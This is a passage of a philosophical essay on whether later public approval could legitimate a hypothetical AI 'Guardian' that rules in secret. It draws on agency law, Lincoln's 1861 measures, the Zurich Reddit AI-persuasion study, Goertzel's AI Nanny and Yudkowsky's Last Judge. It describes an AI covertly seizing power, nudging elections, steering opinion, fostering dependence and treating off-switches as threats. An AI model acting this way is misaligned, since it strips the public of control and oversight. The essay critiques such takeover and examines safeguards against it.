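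The rules on timing exist mainly to protect outsiders from a principal who delays. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well while the other party is stuck. German law lets the other party demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. When an AI discloses its secret rule late, the supposed agent is the one who can wait, because the AI can see how its rule turns out and confess once the public has no alternatives left.

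According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyal conduct only if the agent disclosed the facts and also acted in good faith and dealt fairly in obtaining the consent. Similarly, according to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, shareholders' approval of a disloyal act must be knowing and uncoerced. A Guardian that had spent decades shaping the values by which people would judge it would have trouble meeting that standard, even if it confessed fully.

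### Saying yes to avoid something worse

DeMott notes that a principal may ratify an act because refusing would lose them more. Suppose your agent lends your money to a friend without permission, and the friend goes bankrupt. You file a claim in the bankruptcy because otherwise you'll get nothing, and in doing so you treat the loan as valid. But under the Restatement, the agent still owes you whatever you fail to recover.

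Something similar happens when people vote to keep the Guardian because removing it would be ruinous. Their vote can justify keeping the water running, but it doesn't clear the Guardian of having taken power without asking, just as your claim in the bankruptcy doesn't clear the agent.

The law also allows a principal to approve an agent's deal with others without giving up every claim against the agent. English law lets a principal ratify a deal for some purposes and still sue the agent who made it, and French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while reserving rights against the agent. A public could do something similar after a century of nudged elections. It would be cruel to cancel every marriage, pension and land title that depended on a law the Guardian had arranged, so people could confirm those laws for the sake of everyone who had relied on them and still refuse to approve the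 Guardian's conduct.

They couldn't be as selective towards outsiders. Most legal systems don't let a principal keep a contract and disown the lies that secured it. If the Guardian used forged telegrams to obtain a favourable border treaty, the country that ratified it would have to answer to its neighbour for the forgeries.

### A rescuer who was never an agent

All of this assumes that someone was appointed as an agent, or at least claimed to be one. Under the Restatement, agency begins when a principal agrees that someone will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person accepts. The Guardian's public never agreed to such an arrangement and had no control over the Guardian.

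In the case that the American Law Institute reported in 2018, a firm that found customers for other companies sent unlawful text messages. A recipient sued three lenders and two marketing companies, claiming they had ratified the messages. Four of the five could not have ratified them, because the firm wasn't their agent and had never claimed to be. The fifth employed the firm as its agent but wasn't bound either, because it didn't know about the violation and had no reason to investigate.

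American law lets a principal ratify an agent's act even if the agent concealed whom he was working for, though English law doesn't. The defender might compare the Guardian to such an agent, but in those cases the principal is hidden from the outsider who deals with the agent, while under covert rule the principals themselves don't know they have an agent.

A better comparison is with a neighbour who mends your roof in a storm while you are abroad, though you didn't ask him to and he isn't your agent. Under the German Civil Code, he can recover his costs if he acted in your interest and as you would have wished. You can also approve what he did even if he can't show that. But he must tell you as soon as practicable and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for your decision. The rule doesn't forbid acting without permission in an emergency, but a neighbour who mended the roof, moved in,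 and told you thirty years later could not rely on it.

In April 1803 American diplomats agreed, without authority, to make the Louisiana Purchase, which roughly doubled the size of the country and cost more than the yearly federal budget. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge* (1803), Jefferson admitted that the Constitution made no provision for holding foreign territory. He expected Congress to pay, and then to ask the nation for a constitutional amendment approving an act it had not authorised. He compared the government to a guardian who invests his ward's money in neighbouring land and tells him when he comes of age, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". If the ward disavowed him, the guardian would have to get out of the trouble as best he could.

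The guardian in Jefferson's comparison makes himself bear the consequences of a refusal, whereas the Guardian of late disclosure arranges things so that the public bears them. Jefferson's own conduct was less impressive than his comparison. He was confident that nobody would disavow him, so he dropped the amendment, and the Senate approved the treaty that October without one. The ward in his story did not represent the people already living in Louisiana, including enslaved people and Native Americans, and nobody asked for their approval. Still, when he wrote the letter, Congress had not yet approved the treaty or paid for it, so a refusal would have stopped the purchase.

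### Breaking the law in the open

Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* turned something like Jefferson's comparison into a general proposal, the extra-legal measures model. Governments in an emergency usually either insist that ordinary law still applies or write exceptions into it. Gross thought neither is always adequate. In his model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can protect the public may commit it, but must openly acknowledge it. The people, directly or through their representatives, then decide whether to hold her legally responsible and require her to make amends, or to approve the act after the fact.

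There is a reason to prefer the model to a law with exceptions, even though the model may look more permissive. Mokrosinska doubts that any rule can limit appeals to necessity, including rules that define legal exceptions. In her essay for the Blog of the APA, she cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who argues that a government can use an unforeseen emergency to justify suspending the exceptions' own limits. If officials can always find an exception inside the law, it may be safer to keep the act illegal, so that the official has to worry about the consequences.

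The worry that the public might refuse approval is supposed to deter officials from acting on a pretext. If refusal carries a penalty of 10, and the public would refuse to approve one in five honest emergencies and four in five pretexts, an honest official faces an expected penalty of 2 and a dishonest one a penalty of 8. The prospect of judgement therefore discourages the dishonest official much more. If nobody can refuse, the expected penalty is 0 for both.

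The figures overstate how well the public judges. Frightened people approve of a great deal, particularly when the harm falls on others. In 1942, President Roosevelt issued an order that led to the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress passed a law to enforce it within weeks and did not apologise until 1988. Many of the people the army removed were immigrants who could not vote because the law barred them from becoming citizens. So even freely given approval can come from people other than those who were harmed.

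#### Lincoln in 1861

Abraham Lincoln's first months in office are the best-known case of acting first and seeking approval afterwards. Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, when Congress was not in session. Lincoln called Congress to meet on 4 July and in the meantime took several steps that arguably only Congress could take. He told Congress that he had taken them "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them.

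| Lincoln's measure | What Congress did | What it could still refuse in July |
|---|---|---|
| Called up 75,000 militia for three months | Approved it in August | Very little, since the three months were nearly over |
| Blockaded Southern ports | Approved his orders to the navy in August | The rest of the blockade, and the keeping of captured ships |
| Recruited three-year volunteers and enlarged the regular army and navy | Approved it in August | Pay and supplies for nearly the whole three years |
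| Let the army suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review his detention, between Philadelphia and Washington | Left it out of the August approval, and passed its own law on suspension in March 1863 | Further detentions, but not the weeks that prisoners had already lost |

Congress treated the measures separately. Its August act declared Lincoln's military orders as valid as if Congress had authorised them beforehand, but did not mention habeas corpus. A resolution that would have covered all the measures never came to a final vote. Senator John Sherman of Ohio approved of what Lincoln did but declined to ratify it. He said in the same speech that he would have done exactly what Lincoln did and that he couldn't declare on his oath as a senator that it was legal.

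Congress's verdict was not ideal. The Union had just lost the first major battle of the war, at Bull Run, and Congress attached its approval to a bill raising soldiers' pay, which few members would have wanted to vote against. Most members from the seceding states had left. Refusing to fund the new regiments might have lost the war, so Congress was under some of the pressure that a dependent public feels. But it could have replaced Lincoln's measures with its own, or impeached him, and the government could still have functioned. Voters would also judge his party in 1862 and Lincoln himself in 1864. When Congress finally legislated on habeas corpus, it gave officials a defence against lawsuits over arrests, which suggests that such lawsuits had been a real threat.

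Ratification was also disputed where it affected other people. Shipowners whose vessels the navy had seized before Congress met took their case to the Supreme Court, which ruled for the government in 1863 by five votes to four. The majority thought that Lincoln hadn't needed approval, but added that if he had, Congress had supplied it. The four dissenters said that captures made without authority were void and that later ratification could not make them valid. The same concern arises in agency law when a principal approves an act after a third party's position has changed.

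One of Lincoln's measures does resemble late disclosure. In the spring of 1861 he had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York for military purposes, because he doubted the loyalty of some government employees. He did not explain this to Congress until May 1862, after the House had censured his former war secretary over army purchases. By then Congress could object to the advance, but it was too late to prevent it.

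The blockade and the call for volunteers were different, because Lincoln announced them in proclamations. Newspapers printed them, opponents attacked them for weeks before Congress met, and most of what he had started could still be stopped. When a Guardian confesses late, its rule can no longer be undone. Nobody argued against that rule while it was going on, and the Guardian faced no uncertainty about whether the public would let it continue. Under Gross's model, an official must take a personal risk for the public's sake. A Guardian that removes this risk before asking for judgement has acted illegally without the risk that was meant to discipline such acts.

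### Glad that someone did it

Sherman's position may be the best the Guardian can hope for. It resembles what David Owen calls vindication, where an act remains wrong but, all things considered, there is no reason to regret it. Mokrosinska's essay for the Blog of the APA also distinguishes vindication from justification, which requires reasons that someone could give independently and in advance. Vindication applies when no such reasons are available.

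Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, applies the distinction to state secrets. Citizens can't consent to or dissent from a policy they know nothing about, so secrecy seems to leave it without democratic authorisation. Her example is the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed. The programme rested on judgements about how much risk to accept and how much privacy to give up for safety, and reasonable citizens disagreed about both. In her view, necessity doesn't supply that authorisation, but a secret that was never legitimate may still be vindicated.

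Vindication suits the Guardian's case because it doesn't require anyone to have been able to refuse. It depends on whether there is reason for regret, which a vote can't settle. The Guardian might therefore be vindicated even if its public hated it, and it can't claim vindication merely because its public is glad. Harman's young mother, for example, had chosen badly even though she was glad of her child.

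It also matters whose regrets count. Mokrosinska discusses the Polish government's refusal to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons in Poland between 2002 and 2004. Polish leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia, and a Pole who worries about Russia today might be glad that they put the alliance first. The prisoners have good reason to regret it, and in 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated the rights of two of them. If vindication requires that nobody have reason for regret, almost no government will achieve it, but if it requires only that the community as a whole have none, the majority can vindicate what it did to a few people. Mokrosinska writes of the political community's regrets, which leaves open whether the Guardian could be vindicated even if the families of people it let die had reason to regret what it did.

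Vindication also comes too late to guide the decision to rule. In its first year the Guardian could not have known that it would be vindicated, however good its forecasts were, and it was risking other people's lives and institutions. If it defends its rule by claiming to have prevented a catastrophe, it may still control the evidence for that claim.

Agency law suggests that Gross and Mokrosinska can both be right, though they seem to disagree. Gross lets the people approve an illegal act afterwards, while Mokrosinska denies that vindication makes such an act justified. The people can decide that an official won't go to prison and that her orders will stand, as if she had had authority, but they can't make it true that she had it when she acted. Mokrosinska asks, but doesn't answer, whether courts should exempt such officials from punishment, or whether the public should excuse or even endorse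 what they did.

### Telling the subjects afterwards

Psychologists sometimes have to mislead people to study them. Volunteers who know that an experiment is about conformity may deliberately avoid conforming. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would work. It forbids deception in studies that researchers can expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

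Debriefing volunteers after a deceptive experiment looks like a respectable form of late disclosure, and the defender may cite it. A volunteer can't get back the half-hour or undo the embarrassment of having agreed with a roomful of actors. But she did agree to take part in a study of some kind, and the code requires the researchers to tell her the truth while she can still withhold her data. If she lets them use the data, she authorises only that use, though she may also forgive the deception.

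Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. Without telling the members, they used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the argument. The researchers also falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent.

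The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After finishing the study, the researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators, who told the users on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied, since people with worse motives could do the same. In a draft of their results, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones.

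By the time of the disclosure, users could not take back what they had confided to a trauma counsellor who didn't exist. Someone whose view had shifted could reconsider it, but only if they remembered the thread and learned which accounts were false. People who had only read the threads might never learn of the disclosure. Nobody had agreed to be in a study, so the disclosure could not rely on any earlier consent.

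Users could still affect the future of the research, and they were angry enough to try. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publishing the results. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then said they would not publish. The disclosure led to something like accountability because there was a paper to stop, a university with power over its staff, and a company that could take legal action. The researchers had made the same argument as the Guardian, that the work was important and openness would have ruined it, and the people they made it to were able to reject it.

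If the users had been delighted instead, their approval could have authorised publication, but they would still have been deceived for four months in a study they had not agreed to join.

### Four Guardians and their votes

The conditions from agency law and the refusal test give different results depending on when the Guardian confesses and what has happened to its public by then. The table covers cases where each Guardian publishes everything it knows, and where the publics under value lock-in and dependence each have a working off-switch. None of the four Guardians was ever anyone's agent, so in strict law none could obtain ratification. The table therefore allows the public to adopt an act by someone who was never its agent, if the other conditions are met.

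| Condition | Before any lock-in | After institutional lock-in | After value lock-in | Under dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know the material facts? | Possibly, and some witnesses and records outside the Guardian's control survive | Only so far as they can check its account | As after institutional lock-in, and they weigh the facts by standards it taught them | Only if they can check how harmful removal would be |
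| Are they capable, and did the Guardian deal fairly in getting their consent? | Capable, and fairly treated if it hasn't prepared them to agree | Capable, but it waited until they had no choice | Doubtful, because it shaped the judges | Capable, but not fairly treated if it created the need |
| Is it early enough for the answer to matter? | Yes for its future rule, no for its past | No | Yes, though earlier values may have no defenders left | Barely, since the alternatives have decayed |
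| Does the vote have a specific object? | If the ballot separates its acts | If the ballot separates its acts | If the ballot separates its acts | If the ballot separates its acts |
| Would a no take effect? | Yes | No | Yes, but hardly anyone could want to say it | Yes, at a ruinous price |
| What can a yes do? | Appoint the Guardian from now on, and settle claims about the past | Express approval, and perhaps forgive | Appoint it in form, with little weight as a judgement | Keep it in place for now, without clearing it |

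## What would let a later public refuse

A well-meaning Guardian might accept that a verdict authorises nothing unless people could have refused, and ask what it should do differently. Its builders might ask the same question earlier, when the answer would be more useful.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make timing part of their definition of control. If a decision can't be reversed, people control it only if they can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become effectively irreversible. For a later verdict on the Guardian to be real, someone would have to arrange five things while people could still get rid of it:

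1. People learn of its rule before they lose the power to end it, on a date the Guardian can't move.
2. They can check its account against evidence it doesn't control.
3. They have working alternatives to the services it provides.
4. They can remove it without its consent.
5. It doesn't steer what they think about its rule.

A later public could refuse the AI's rule if it learned of that rule in time, had alternatives and had a means of removing the AI. Its answer would be meaningful as a judgement if people had independent evidence and the AI had not steered their opinions.

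It is easy to set a disclosure date and then evade it. In 1992 the US Congress ordered the release of all government records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, but let the president postpone releases that would do identifiable harm. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both used the exception, and some files stayed closed until 2025. A Guardian with a similar exception could always argue that people weren't ready. The date also has to come early, because repeated temporary extensions can make rule permanent. Builders who don't know when the Guardian's rule will become irreversible should probably plan for disclosure within months or a few years.

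Keeping alternatives in working order costs money every year and looks like waste. A town that wanted to be able to manage without the Guardian might have to run its old pumping station one weekend a month, even though the new system had never failed.

A ban on steering opinion needs limits, because anything a ruler does well makes that ruler more popular. The Guardian may save a harvest and take the credit once people know about its rule, but it may not stop a critic of machine rule from being published. While its rule is secret, people have no opinion of it, so the ban has to cover their views on AI and self-government in general.

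### An AI nanny with a time limit

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes an AI ruler that must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent technological disasters while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point when AI advances far beyond human intelligence. Its programming would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, and from doing anything whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

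The inhibition against unpopular actions would prevent most covert rule, since a strong majority would presumably oppose an AI that tipped their referendums. But the Nanny has to predict what people would say instead of asking them, and if it acts in secret, they can't tell it that it has guessed wrong.

Goertzel would prefer that an open, international and democratic project build the Nanny, partly because its developers would find it harder to hide an override that made the Nanny obey only them. He also finds it conceivable that somebody would install the Nanny without asking everyone's permission, but if the project were open, people would at least know who was ruling them.

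A later public still couldn't remove the AI. Goertzel considers the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw in his proposed AI Nanny shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. His entire reply is "Oops." He also wants the Nanny to end disease and scarcity and to block technologies that threaten its other goals. People would then rely on it for food and medicine, and it would have reason to treat any serious rival or reliable way of shutting it down as a threat.

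The time limit gives the public less than it seems to, because the Nanny hands over to another AI. If nobody has solved the hard problems by then, Goertzel suggests that people might relaunch the Nanny for another couple of hundred years. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. In 1789 Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. James Madison thought this impractical. But by Jefferson's count, the Nanny would rule about ten electorates, and at most the first would have had a say.

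Goertzel calls the Nanny odious but defends it as better than the realistic alternatives. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably acts for humanity's good. If so, the Nanny would give people little extra time, because anyone who could build it safely could nearly build a Friendly AI. Even if Goertzel is right about the alternatives, he gives people a reason to accept the Nanny's rule but no way to end it.

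### A judge who can only say yes or no

A check could also operate before the AI takes power. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. Before starting it irrevocably, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only let the AI go ahead or stop it.

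Yudkowsky limits the judge's answer to one bit, yes or no, so that neither the programmers nor the judge can take over the future by editing it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. But repeated vetoes can also steer the outcome. A judge who rejects plans until she sees one she likes has in effect chosen it, and choosing one plan out of sixteen takes four bits. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, or 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence.

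He also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. A Last Judge might reject a good future for reasons just as bad. Late disclosure has the opposite problem, because its judges come at the end, when they can't stop anything and the ruler may have shaped their values.

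Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, imagines ancient Greeks building such an AI. If they looked at its output, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat, and override it. If they refused to look, they might miss an error that turned their world into paperclips. Arbital's compromise is to let one person look and answer "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". The programmers would then learn nothing they could use to adjust the result to their taste.

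In another version, the project's contributors get an up-or-down vote, but the AI casts it for them by extrapolating what they would want. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* describes a thought experiment in which an extrapolated verdict goes badly wrong by approving an AI that wants to hurt the judge. A living judge who understood the plan would presumably have said no.

The Last Judge's main advantage is that she decides before anyone depends on the AI, when a refusal leaves humanity no worse off. But the builders choose her, her only evidence is the AI's own forecast, and her veto ends once she says yes. After that, Yudkowsky relies on the AI to predict what would make people scream later and change the rules in advance. He also guesses that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning. A later public would then have little to check and no veto.

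### Debating the secrecy in public

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that a government may keep a policy secret only if the decision to do so is itself public and open to debate. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reports that Thompson calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy". For example, a legislature can debate whether to have a secret intelligence budget, and publish the total, without revealing what the money buys.

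The principle can permit quite a lot of secrecy. American officials sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, when either answer would reveal what they are protecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no reason to reject even this practice, if people publicly discuss the legitimate grounds for it and procedures prevent officials from using other grounds. Unlike Sidgwick's esoteric morality, the practice doesn't require anyone to hide that the state sometimes acts on secret grounds. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI companies, which could withhold the contents of a decision record for a stated reason and period, but never hide that the record exists.

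Under this principle, people would have to know that an AI might act as their guardian, and argue about whether to let it. It could then keep the particulars secret, such as which laboratories it was watching. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* places state secrets on a continuum from deep to shallow, and the Guardian would become a shallow one. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people find it hard to request information that they don't know exists. Once they knew about the Guardian, they could demand records, keep the old waterworks running and insist on an off-switch.

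But the debate doesn't provide any of these by itself, and people who have approved a secret programme still can't see whether it stays within its limits. The debate could also be too vague to mean much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a policy survives publicity more easily when it is worded more generally. Almost any legislature would agree that the state may use advanced technology to protect its citizens, and the Guardian could claim that this agreement covered everything it did.

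### Trustees who know

Pozen also recommends that branches and agencies of government oversee one another's secret activities where possible. Under a similar arrangement, a small group of trustees might know about the Guardian from the beginning while it stayed hidden from everyone else. They could collect evidence, test a means of shutting it down, and tell the public on a fixed date. Legislatures already let small committees oversee intelligence agencies.

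Mokrosinska's essay for the Blog of the APA distinguishes two ways secrecy harms democracy. People can't hold officials to account for things they don't know about, and they have no part in making the policies they live under. Good trustees could question the Guardian for the public, which would reduce the first harm, but the public would still have had no say in the policies.

The people questioning the AI might misjudge it. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, expects companies to keep their first human-level AI secret for months while they use it to build better ones. Only a few dozen people would then be judging whether the AI was trustworthy, and he thinks they would most likely wrongly decide that it was.

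Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, also explains why developers who wanted to seize power would still tell the US president about their project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would first think the whistleblower was a traitor. Trustees who had kept the Guardian's secret for ten years would be in much the same position as an involved president, since disclosure would expose them too.

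Adding trustees makes it more likely that at least one is independent, but also that at least one reveals the secret. In this invented example, each trustee has a 50% chance of having fallen under the Guardian's influence and a 0.1% chance each year of revealing the secret. New trustees replace those who die.

| Number of trustees | Chance that at least one is independent | Chance that the secret lasts sixty years |
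|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.2% |

The middle column is too optimistic because it treats the trustees as independent of one another. If the Guardian or a single founder picks them all, a hundred may be no safer than one. An honest trustee also needs the power to act alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket. Delaying a launch usually does little harm, but a single rash trustee with that power could switch off a Guardian that was keeping millions of people alive.

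Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make the race to build AI more dangerous. He has since concluded that rivals are racing anyway and that spies will get them much of the information they want. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He now wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. Many more people could then find the decision-makers' mistakes, though the same few people would still make the decisions.

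### Why the safeguards spoil the secret

Ten thousand researchers would be excellent overseers of a Guardian, but they couldn't keep it secret. The other proposals provide the following safeguards.

| Condition | AI Nanny | Last Judge | Public debate about secrecy | Trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely disclosure on a fixed date | Yes, if its makers build it openly | Only to the judge | Yes, in general terms | To the trustees, who may or may not tell the public |
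| Evidence people can check | None required | Only the AI's forecast | Only if inspectors can get it | Yes, but only for the trustees |
| Working alternatives | No, and it may block them | Yes, before launch | Possible once people know they need them | Only if the trustees find another excuse for them |
| Removal without its consent | No | Before launch only | Only if people build a means | Yes, if the trustees have a switch that works |
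| No steering of opinion | Only if it predicts that most people would object | No safeguard after launch | No, but people know to look for it | The trustees can look for it |

Some preparations don't require anyone to know about the Guardian. Engineers could maintain old waterworks in case of a solar storm, and archivists could keep paper records in case of fire. But showing that a shutdown works on the Guardian requires telling somebody about it, and so does having it inspected. The public also has to learn of the Guardian's rule while there is still time to refuse it.

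Making the later verdict more real makes the secrecy less complete, because each inspector or trustee is another person who could talk. If the Guardian removes that risk by keeping the evidence, the date and the switch to itself, people have only its promise to step down.

The conflict would remain even if the trustees never revealed the secret. If the Guardian hides because it expects people to switch it off, a safeguard that lets them switch it off defeats the purpose of hiding. Keeping particular facts secret, such as the recipe for a virus, doesn't cause this conflict.

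A Guardian can reduce the conflict by ruling in secret only briefly. If it acted secretly for six months to stop an attack, then announced itself while everything could still work without it, people would have lost six months of self-government but could decide what happened next. Some emergencies may last sixty years, as the Guardian's defender may reply, and survival may matter more than a real verdict. In that case, the Guardian has given up the verdict to keep people alive, and should admit this when it confesses.

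### Consenting in advance

Perhaps people could give permission beforehand. A country might vote to let an AI govern in secret whenever the AI judged this necessary, by methods it needn't reveal. Nobody would know whether the secret rule had started. The Guardian could later say that it had the permission of people who were free to refuse.

Democratic theory partly supports this idea. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) argues that a democratic state's authority includes a right to keep some decisions secret, but that governments have no right to privacy against their citizens. Her reason is that a private matter is nobody else's business, while a state secret is still open to demands for oversight and control. A vote that freed the Guardian from all oversight would give it something closer to privacy.

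The people who voted would at least have consented. Thompson suggested that citizens might well agree to some secret policies if they had the chance. He may be right, but if they never actually agreed, they have no consent to withdraw.

A later public could withdraw advance consent without knowing whether a Guardian existed. They could vote every ten years on whether to keep allowing secret guardianship, and the permission could lapse unless a majority renewed it.

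If a later public voted to end the Guardian's rule, they couldn't tell whether it had obeyed and left or had stayed in secret. They would also have no record to judge it by, because ten years of good secret rule might look just like ten years of luck. And a Guardian willing to steer opinion could make sure they never voted against it. People could deal with these problems by appointing inspectors and testing an off switch, but then some of them would have to know about the Guardian while it ruled.

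The closest legal model is a general power of attorney, which lets someone act for you in matters you haven't listed. You can normally revoke it and demand an account of what the person did. Advance consent to the Guardian would give the same broad permission without the protections that make it reasonable to give.

Voters might want to make their consent irrevocable, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. But his crew could see him, and they untied him once the ship had passed. In *On Liberty*, Mill defended people's freedom to make nearly any choice about their own lives, but he opposed enforcing a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, because it gave up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. A permanent vote for the Guardian would also bind people who weren't yet born and never consented to it.

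### Rules for present-day AI

AI companies already write rules about power for their current systems. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It lists three questions for judging whether power is legitimate: whether people gained it by a fair process or by fraud, coercion or deception; whether it is subject to meaningful checks and others can later contest or undo it; and whether its holders use it openly. A Guardian that ruled in secret until nobody could remove it would fail on all three counts. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that could become effectively irrevocable, and wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

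The constitution also covers an AI in a position similar to the Guardian's. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident, and even correct, that defying human oversight would do good in a particular case. It still asks Claude not to defy oversight, because people don't have Claude's evidence and should be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. A Guardian that did as Anthropic asks would not start ruling in secret, however good its forecasts were.

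Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow such rules, and a company can rewrite them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think Anthropic is right to tell its models never to resist being shut down, but say this leaves open who controls the off switch, who decides to use it, and who is accountable if they don't.
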